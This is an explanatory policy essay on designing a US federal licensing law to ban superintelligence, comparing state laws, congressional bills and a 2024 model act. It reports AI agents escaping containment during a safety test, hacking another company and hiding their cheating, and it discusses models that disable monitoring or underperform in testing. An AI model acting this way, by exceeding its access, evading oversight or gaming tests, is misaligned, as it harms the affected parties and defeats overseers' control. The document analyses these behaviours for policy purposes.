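# Designing a United States licensing statute that prohibits the development of superintelligence

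## What it means to ban superintelligence through a licensing law

A licensing law makes it unlawful to do something without official permission. Airline pilots, banks and nuclear power plants in the United States all work under such laws. Several bills and model acts drafted since 2023 would require developers to get a federal licence to build or release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They would offer no licence for superintelligence, which here means an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026.

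### Training, weights and compute

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. Each takes in text, images or other data as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and returns an output. The multipliers are called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Computers set the weights automatically in a training run. They feed the model examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words of data. Developers usually follow the main run with fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

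A trained model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. For the commonest designs, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training data)

A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years for that run, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the state's AI transparency law, already defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any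 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

### Statutes, rules and orders

A licensing system uses three legal instruments. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule (or regulation) is a general command that a government agency writes under power the statute gives it. An order is the agency's decision about a particular party, such as a decision to grant a company a licence, fine it, or make it stop an activity.

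All three appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The statute itself requires developers to report serious incidents. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of New York's. The office can also, after notice and a hearing, penalise an individual developer that operates without a required filing.

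How long a ban is likely to last depends on the legal instrument used to impose it. An agency under new leadership can withdraw its own rule if it follows the proper procedure. An order binds only the party it names. A prohibition written into the statute with no end date stays in force under every later administration until Congress repeals it. Advocates of prohibition want this kind of ban for superintelligence.

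### Why a ban on the finished product comes too late

The simplest ban would make building a superintelligent system a crime punishable by prison, but prosecutors would have no completed offence to charge until the system existed. By then, an employee, an intruder or the system itself might copy its weights. Before a training run starts, a developer can state how much compute it will use, what data will go in and where the chips are, but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Developers learn this by testing the model during and after the run, and users often discover further abilities after release.

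AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they pointed to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. Those agents were nowhere near superintelligence by the definition above, and one incident cannot show how often such things happen. But the attack occurred during a test, and a law triggered by commercial release would not cover that stage.

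The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the race to superintelligence, raised the same problem about an earlier Senate bill, which would make developers disclose their systems to the Department of Energy before deployment. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but faults it for requiring nothing before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. Without earlier disclosure, the government cannot know what companies have already built. This seems right, but disclosure alone would not give the government any power to stop a dangerous training run.

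Harsh penalties can deter developers from building superintelligence only if they can tell when they are close to it. A defender of the simple ban could argue that executives facing twenty years in prison would keep well away from the threshold, but a developer who honestly believes that the next model will fall short of it has no reason to hold back. If that forecast proves wrong, a jury may find that nobody intended the result. Punishment would also do little good if the system had already escaped control.

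An agency can attach conditions to a training licence that apply throughout the run, so it doesn't have to rely only on predictions made at the start. This matters because a regulator is no wiser than the developer, and if nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, an agency that approves or refuses a run on the basis of predictions is guessing too. Suppose a company applies to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. The agency grants the licence on condition that the company pauses at every tenth of the run, tests for a list of warning signs, keeps the weights on isolated machines and stops if a test comes back positive. At the sixth pause, a test shows that the model can disable its own monitoring software. The company must now stop. If it carries on, it breaks the law, although nobody has built a superintelligence and perhaps nobody was about to. The offence is training in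 breach of a licence, which a prosecutor can prove from logs.

This only works if the tests are good. A model that performs worse in testing than in use would pass the tests at every pause, and the wording of the statute can't fix that.

### The two classes

The statute regulates two classes of AI system. Nobody can get a licence for a system in the prohibited class. The licensed class consists of less capable systems that a company may build or release with the agency's permission. The law requires these systems to be monitored because further training or modification could move them into the prohibited class. The great majority of AI software falls into neither class and needs no permission.

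*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, describes a version of this structure that begins with a pause. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. The banned class includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model could therefore be prohibited for what it could easily become, and ordinary development work could fall on either side of the boundary between the classes.

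For systems in the licensed class, the agency weighs risks, sets conditions and can revise its decisions. It has no such discretion over systems in the prohibited class, because Congress has already banned them. Many of the legal disputes under such a statute would therefore be about whether a system partway through training has crossed into the prohibited class.

Deciding how broad to make the licensed class is harder than it looks. If the class is narrow, a developer might go from unregulated work to a prohibited system in a single training run, with no regulatory review in between. A broad class gives early warning, but it makes many companies and universities ask permission for work that would never have led to anything dangerous. Supporters and opponents of licensing disagree mostly about that burden, and their views depend on how suddenly they expect abilities to appear. Those who expect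 sudden jumps will want a broad class, while those who expect slow, visible progress can accept a narrow one.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

Since 1954, American law has divided nuclear technology into two classes, one that private companies may build under licence and one that they may not build at all. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had kept the technology as a government monopoly. The Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors under licence but still prohibited private nuclear weapons. The prohibition is in section 92, "Prohibition", in the chapter on military uses, and the licence requirement is in section 101, "License Required", which opens the next chapter (U.S. Congress, 1954).

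As it stands in the U.S. Code, Section 101 forbids anyone in the United States to make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a "utilization or production facility" without a licence from the Commission, originally the Atomic Energy Commission and now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A utilization facility is, roughly, a reactor, and a production facility makes or separates material that could go into a bomb. The choice of verbs matters for an AI statute, because possessing a facility without a licence is an offence even if the owner never switches it on. The section makes an exception for the government's own military programme.

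The Act also licenses industrial and commercial facilities separately from those used for medical therapy or research and development. Until 1970 the Commission could issue a commercial licence only after finding that the type of facility had been developed far enough to be "of practical value", and early power reactors ran on research licences instead. An AI statute could similarly keep a new type of system in an experimental category, under closer supervision, until the agency understood it better.

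In 2004, Congress extended the ban on atomic weapons to conduct outside the United States and to anyone who knowingly takes part in developing such a weapon, receives one, or possesses one and threatens to use it. A person can now break the law long before a bomb exists. Congress evidently did not think that banning the finished weapon was enough, even though nobody could mistake an atomic bomb for something else.

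### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear control relies on a physical bottleneck, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants, rare skills and years of work. The 1954 Act regulates the material from an early stage. It has separate chapters on uranium and thorium ("source material") and on radioactive by-products, and it provides for licences and reports for transfers of source material. Inspectors can weigh the stock and notice when some is missing.

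Weights have none of these properties. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to notice. A copy costs almost nothing to make, can cross a border in hours, and can't be recalled. State law has barely begun to deal with this. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois repeat that definition. A federal statute designed to guard weights would have to count the theft itself as an incident, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

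Specialised chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that draw a conspicuous amount of power. Licensing proposals therefore focus heavily on compute. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than fissile material. The same chips are used for weather forecasting and film production, and while physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, better training methods keep lowering the compute a given ability requires.

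Permitted and prohibited objects are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear energy. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb however badly the operator behaves, so an official can distinguish it from forbidden material by measuring it. A licensed AI model and a prohibited one might come from the same code, building and staff, and differ by only a few weeks of training. The Atomic Energy Act is still a good guide to the legal structure, but an AI statute would be harder to enforce because the regulator would have to intervene earlier and on less certain evidence.

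### The law in December 2026

No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, and existing rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its central duties start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first of the three to require a yearly independent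 audit. All three laws use the 10^26 threshold and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
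| Published safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing needed to develop or operate a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly |
| Yearly independent audit | Not in SB 53 | None | From 1 January 2028 |

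The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are registrations rather than licences. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without one, but to file it the developer names its owners, addresses and contact persons and pays a fee or a share of the office's costs. Neither act lets the state refuse the filing because the model is dangerous. A company that meets its publishing and reporting duties may train any model, including a superintelligent one.

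California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessment of AI systems, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

The federal executive has so far opposed state AI rules. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order did not itself repeal any state law. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can do so, and has contested each federal attempt since, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC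 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November. Congress could displace the state laws by statute, and a federal licensing act would need to settle whether it does. All three state acts let the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, though Illinois will do so only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

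## Federal proposals from the 2023 licensing framework to the 2026 ban bill

Members of Congress have proposed federal controls on advanced AI every year since 2023, and the proposals differ in the powers they would give the government. An evaluation duty requires a developer to submit its model for testing, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Pre-release approval gives that decision to the government. An emergency stop lets officials shut down a system that is already running. An outright ban prohibits a type of system and leaves no one, including the agency, free to allow it. Advocates of one kind of control often cite bills of another kind as precedents, so it helps to check what each bill would have made unlawful.

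### The 2023 framework

The idea of a federal licence came to Congress partly from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a one-page outline of an AI law. Its first item was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body.

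Companies would have had to register with that body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A licence would have required them to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could have audited applicants. The rest of the page covered lawsuits over AI harms, export controls, transparency and the protection of consumers and children.

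The outline did not ban any system outright. A company could have applied for a license to build a superintelligence, and nothing in the outline would have required the oversight body to refuse. It also set no compute threshold. The outline matters now mainly because a Republican and a Democrat agreed on licensing at all. A detailed statutory version came from outside Congress in 2024, in a model act called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act.

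### Review before release: S. 5616

Five senators introduced a narrower bill in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The sponsors were the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to examine the largest models before their developers deployed them.

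The bill applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that users in the United States could access. A model also had to be either broadly capable or specially designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking. Because of the access condition, a company that kept a powerful model for its own researchers could have argued that the bill did not cover it, although the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run.

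Commerce's new office would have looked for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Its stated purposes include neither loss of human control over AI nor superintelligence. The sponsors wanted to keep American companies ahead of foreign rivals, as the title suggests, and the text discourages new rules that would shut out new entrants. Its hardware provisions covered advanced chips, cloud computing and very large data centres. The smallest data centre covered could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full capacity.

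The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired in the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Testing without a pass mark: S. 2938

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which, unlike their 2023 framework, does not require a licence. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could deploy such a model without meeting those duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

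This requirement falls short of a licence because a developer only has to take part in the testing, and its model doesn't have to pass. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives the department everything it asks for. The testers find that the model hides its abilities and tries to disable its monitoring, both of which count as "scheming behavior" under the bill. They describe this in the formal report that every participant must receive, and they recommend ways to contain the model. The company can still release it the next day, because it has complied with the bill and no clause lets the Secretary of Energy refuse permission.

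A secretary might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since a company that released its system with a request outstanding would risk the daily fine. But the bill allows requests only for what the programme needs, and a court would probably recognise a request meant to cause delay.

S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence, which may be why people cite it as a step towards a ban. After the definitions, the term appears only in instructions to study the subject. The programme must help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and it must develop options for preventing or managing that, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight whose recommendations include licensing requirements. Congress would then have to pass another law before anyone needed a licence.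 If Congress did nothing, the programme would close after seven years.

The bill would still be useful to a later licensing agency, which would need tests that developers could not easily game. Years of classified testing with access to the weights might produce some. But the bill's text supports MIRI's complaint that it acts too late. A company that takes steps to start a training run already counts as a developer, but the bill does not require it to wait for the department before starting.

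In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). They cited swarms of AI agents breaking into public websites and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Hawley made a modest case for the bill, telling reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

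### A construction moratorium and a kill switch

On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, his first bill of the year to slow AI down. Its stated purpose is to impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. The sponsors argued that the halt would allow time to write strong federal rules, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

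Superintelligence appears in the bill's rationale. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also quotes a call by AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

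A construction moratorium would be an imprecise and incomplete control on superintelligence. Companies could keep training larger models on the chips they already have, and better methods would keep increasing what those chips can do. The bill would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier research. The moratorium makes more sense as a way to put pressure on Congress, because only a new law could lift it.

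Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers to give powerful frontier models a shutdown mechanism that a person can activate, and Roll Call reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Officials could do so without first deciding whether a model was superintelligent, and developers would not need permission to build a model. The shutdown power would work only if someone noticed the emergency in time to act.

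### The July 2026 incident

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026, shows how hard it can be to notice a breach. It is central to Sanders and Casar's case for a ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get round OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The release adds that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

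The sponsors quote several of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". The wording is weak evidence of anything, since language models imitate their training text, which includes plenty of fiction about machines in revolt. The break-in and the two-week delay are much better evidence, because they show that a leading developer could lose track of its own systems during a safety test.

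Probably no bill then before Congress would have prevented this. S. 2938 forbids deployment outside the developer's custody, but OpenAI was running these agents itself. The Department of Energy might have examined the underlying model beforehand, but it could not have vetoed the exercise. Homeland Security could hardly have ordered a shutdown during the two weeks when OpenAI didn't know it had a problem. A training licence with conditions on containment would at least have applied to internal work, although OpenAI had its own restrictions and the agents broke them. The incident is therefore a good argument for supervising what companies do before release. It is less relevant to whether Congress should permanently ban superintelligence, because the systems involved were far below that level.

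### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. On the same day OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' release described the bill as forthcoming, although some outlets, including MeriTalk, reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September. The sponsors published the text on 23 September, when it still had no bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

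The pause that accompanies the permanent ban would cover advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). This threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938 and the state laws. About 3,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example could complete a training run of that size in a little over three months. Most outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above the threshold. The pause would therefore stop new work on every leading general-purpose model.

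A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules that apply afterwards. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This would be the most extensive pre-release approval system in any of these proposals, although the bill's title mentions only a ban. The department would also monitor frontier systems and work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

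The pause would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This reverses the incentive in S. 2938, whose programme closes unless Congress renews it. Under the ban bill, companies that wanted to resume training would have a strong reason to help get the department running. But a president or Senate could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, so a temporary measure might last for years without anyone having voted to extend it.

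The ban itself may also cover systems well below superintelligence. In September, Casar highlighted how it treats systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Roll Call reported that the bill bans such systems, while Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference is large because models well short of superintelligence can already deceive people in some circumstances.

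Sanders and Casar argue that they are only holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. A company can rewrite its own policy when a competitor pulls ahead, and a statute would take that option away from all of them at once. However, the companies promised to stop only if safeguards fell short, and none promised to give up superintelligence permanently.

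| Proposal | Main sponsors | Kind of control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for an AI act (September 2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | Licensing, including tests before release | Outline only |
| S. 5616 (December 2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Pre-release review | Expired in January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Evaluation duty | Not enacted |
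| S. 4214 (March 2026) | Sanders | Moratorium on data centre construction | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Lieu, Moran | Emergency stop | Not enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders, Casar | Outright ban, with a pause and then pre-release approval for advanced AI | Not enacted |

### Supporters and critics of the ban

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objects to gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support deserves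 some weight because they work close to the technology and have little to gain professionally by saying this, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, so a ban makes little sense for politicians worried about affordability.

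Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. He is right that the bill would spare some medical AI. A hospital's image-reading software, for example, falls far below 10^25 operations, so the bill would not restrict it. But Castro was talking about more capable systems, and a general-purpose model that helped chemists find drugs would probably fall under the pause. The medical benefit lost would depend on how long the pause lasts and how much of that benefit needs frontier models. Neither side has estimated this loss. The more likely people think a catastrophe is if development continues, the longer a delay they will accept.

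Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, was a more sympathetic critic. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". He had earlier called on Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement on AI.

Competition with China is the hardest objection for the sponsors to answer. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, and that companies could slow down by themselves if they wished. Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His recorded answer was that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own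 tolerance for risk. This is a good reply to Johnson's faith in self-regulation, but it doesn't address what happens if China continues development. For that, the sponsors rely on diplomacy and export controls. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence, and the sponsors' bill would make such agreements American policy without making the domestic ban wait for one.

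### Congress before and after the November elections

Most of the competing bills would require far less than a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want large developers to publish safety frameworks, and their bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams said would provide voluntary guidelines for using AI agents.

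A draft under negotiation in the Senate went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If a bill includes that blocking power, the government would have something close to pre-release approval without any ban on superintelligence. The override would be a serious loss for states that have already passed AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

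None of these proposals passed before the elections. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week autumn recess that ran past Election Day. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News) reported that some House Democrats then asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. In the Senate, opponents blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board in late September.

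The White House preferred to deal with the companies directly. Trump and Johnson met AI executives there at the end of the month, and Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). A voluntary AI accord from that September may influence what companies do, but it makes nothing unlawful, and companies can abandon it without anyone's permission.

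Hawley still pressed for legislation. The day after the White House meeting was reported, he chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents and promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by such agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party. Cantwell later released her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, which Law360 covered in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

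By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the licensing, testing, shutdown or ban proposals. Bills that have not passed will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal can all do so because none of their seats was on the ballot in November. Wu reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) that progressives want the ban to become an issue in the next presidential race.

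The ban bill is far from having the votes to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the bill had no Republican sponsor when it was published. Trump, who in September called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax, can veto bills until January 2029, when the next Congress also ends. Unless he changes his mind, a ban would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law before then.

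## The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024

The Senate framework of September 2023 called for a federal AI licence but did not explain how an agency would decide who got one. In spring 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft statute that did explain this. The group wrote it as a model act, hoping that members of Congress would introduce all or part of it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the act's contents as permits, a new agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection.

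The Center for AI Policy presented the draft as a counterpart to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had written a 284-page report on AI risks for the State Department. Gladstone had approached more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. The draft corresponds to the plan's Line of Effort 4, which called for a regulatory agency and a legal liability framework. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) praises the plan but does not endorse all of its suggestions.

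The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the act clause by clause in *RTFB*. He agrees that the most capable models should need permits, so most of his objections are to the act's drafting.

### The new agency

The act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head with the Senate's consent. The agency's senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation" from later employers.

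These rules would make it harder for companies to capture the agency, but they would also shut out many of the people who know how to train a frontier model. Someone who left a laboratory three years ago would have missed several generations of models. To attract staff, the agency could hire faster than the civil service normally allows and pay 150% of base salary in many posts, though that is still far below what a leading laboratory pays.

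Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected to the agency's funding in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The agency would fund itself from the fines and fees it collects, which he said would tempt it to impose more of them and weaken Congress's control of its budget. The fees have precedent, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Letting an agency keep its fines is harder to defend, because its income would depend on finding violations.

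### Four tiers of concern

The act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Tier 1, "low-concern", covers systems with no capability likely to pose a major security risk and imposes no duties on their developers. Tier 2, "medium-concern", covers systems with a small chance of acquiring such a capability, for instance by turning out somewhat more powerful or less controlled than expected. The agency would need time to apply these loose definitions, so the act starts with a compute threshold. A system whose final training run took fewer than 10^24 operations begins in Tier 1, and one at or above that figure begins in Tier 2 unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier.

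This threshold is a hundredth of the one in the state laws. About 300 of the chips in the earlier example could complete a training run at this threshold in just over three months, so the act would cover many universities and start-ups as well as the large laboratories.

Tier 3, "high-concern", covers systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and any system at or very near the frontier of AI development. A company that builds the best model in the world would therefore need permits even if the model passed every safety test. A Tier 2 system also moves up to Tier 3 if it scores 80% on any of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) listed in the act. Tier 4 covers "extremely high-concern" systems, which the act leaves the agency to define.

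Fixed numbers like these go out of date. Mowshowitz thought 10^24 was too low from the start. The European Union's AI Act has a similar problem with its threshold of 10^25, which covered a handful of models when the law passed. The people who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would bear the heaviest duties, and warned that the threshold might soon no longer fit that assumption. Benchmark thresholds go out of date too. A score of 80% identifies unusual models only while few can reach it. Once most can, it puts nearly every new general-purpose model in Tier 3.

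The act requires the administrator to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz pointed out that the administrator does not have to consider whether a threshold is still necessary. The reviews would therefore probably tighten the thresholds more often than relax them.

### One developer's path to a permit

A hypothetical company, Larkspur, plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations on 1,500 chips. The model starts in Tier 2. Before training, Larkspur must register a plan that gives its identity, the maximum compute, the model's purpose and the location of the training, including any cloud service. The plan must also include the model's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz notes is an odd request before the model exists. Larkspur would presumably enter a forecast.

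Larkspur then has to test the model every month. In the second month, the model scores 83% on one of the listed benchmarks, so Larkspur must stop training and report the result. The model is now in Tier 3, where the act requires four permits.

| Permit | What it covers | Main things the agency scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Identity checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
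| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | Planned capabilities, forecasts, compute budget, protection against escape |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Identity checks on customers, protection against theft, access only for permit holders, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version of one model, for a specified set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, plans for monitoring and shutdown, catastrophic risks |

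To get the training permit, Larkspur must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they are safe, and give a theory that predicts how they will develop. It must plan what to do if the model departs from those predictions, up to halting the run and telling the government. It must also set a compute budget and schedule, guard against the model escaping during training, decide who in the company and the government will receive which information, and plan how to detect unauthorised access.

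The plan for failed predictions may be the most valuable item on this list. Larkspur's theory may well be wrong, but the agency can enforce a commitment to stop when the theory's predictions fail.

The agency also scores Larkspur itself on its plans for insurance and incident reporting, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its resources, reputation and willingness to keep its promises. A panel of three human officials, whom the act calls AI judges, then decides the application. The administrator appoints the judges, and the agency draws each panel at random. Private technical evaluators assist the panel, which has 60 days to act. It can approve or refuse the application, ask for revisions, or attach conditions such as outside audits, penetration testing (hired experts trying to break in), limits on compute, watermarks or compulsory insurance.

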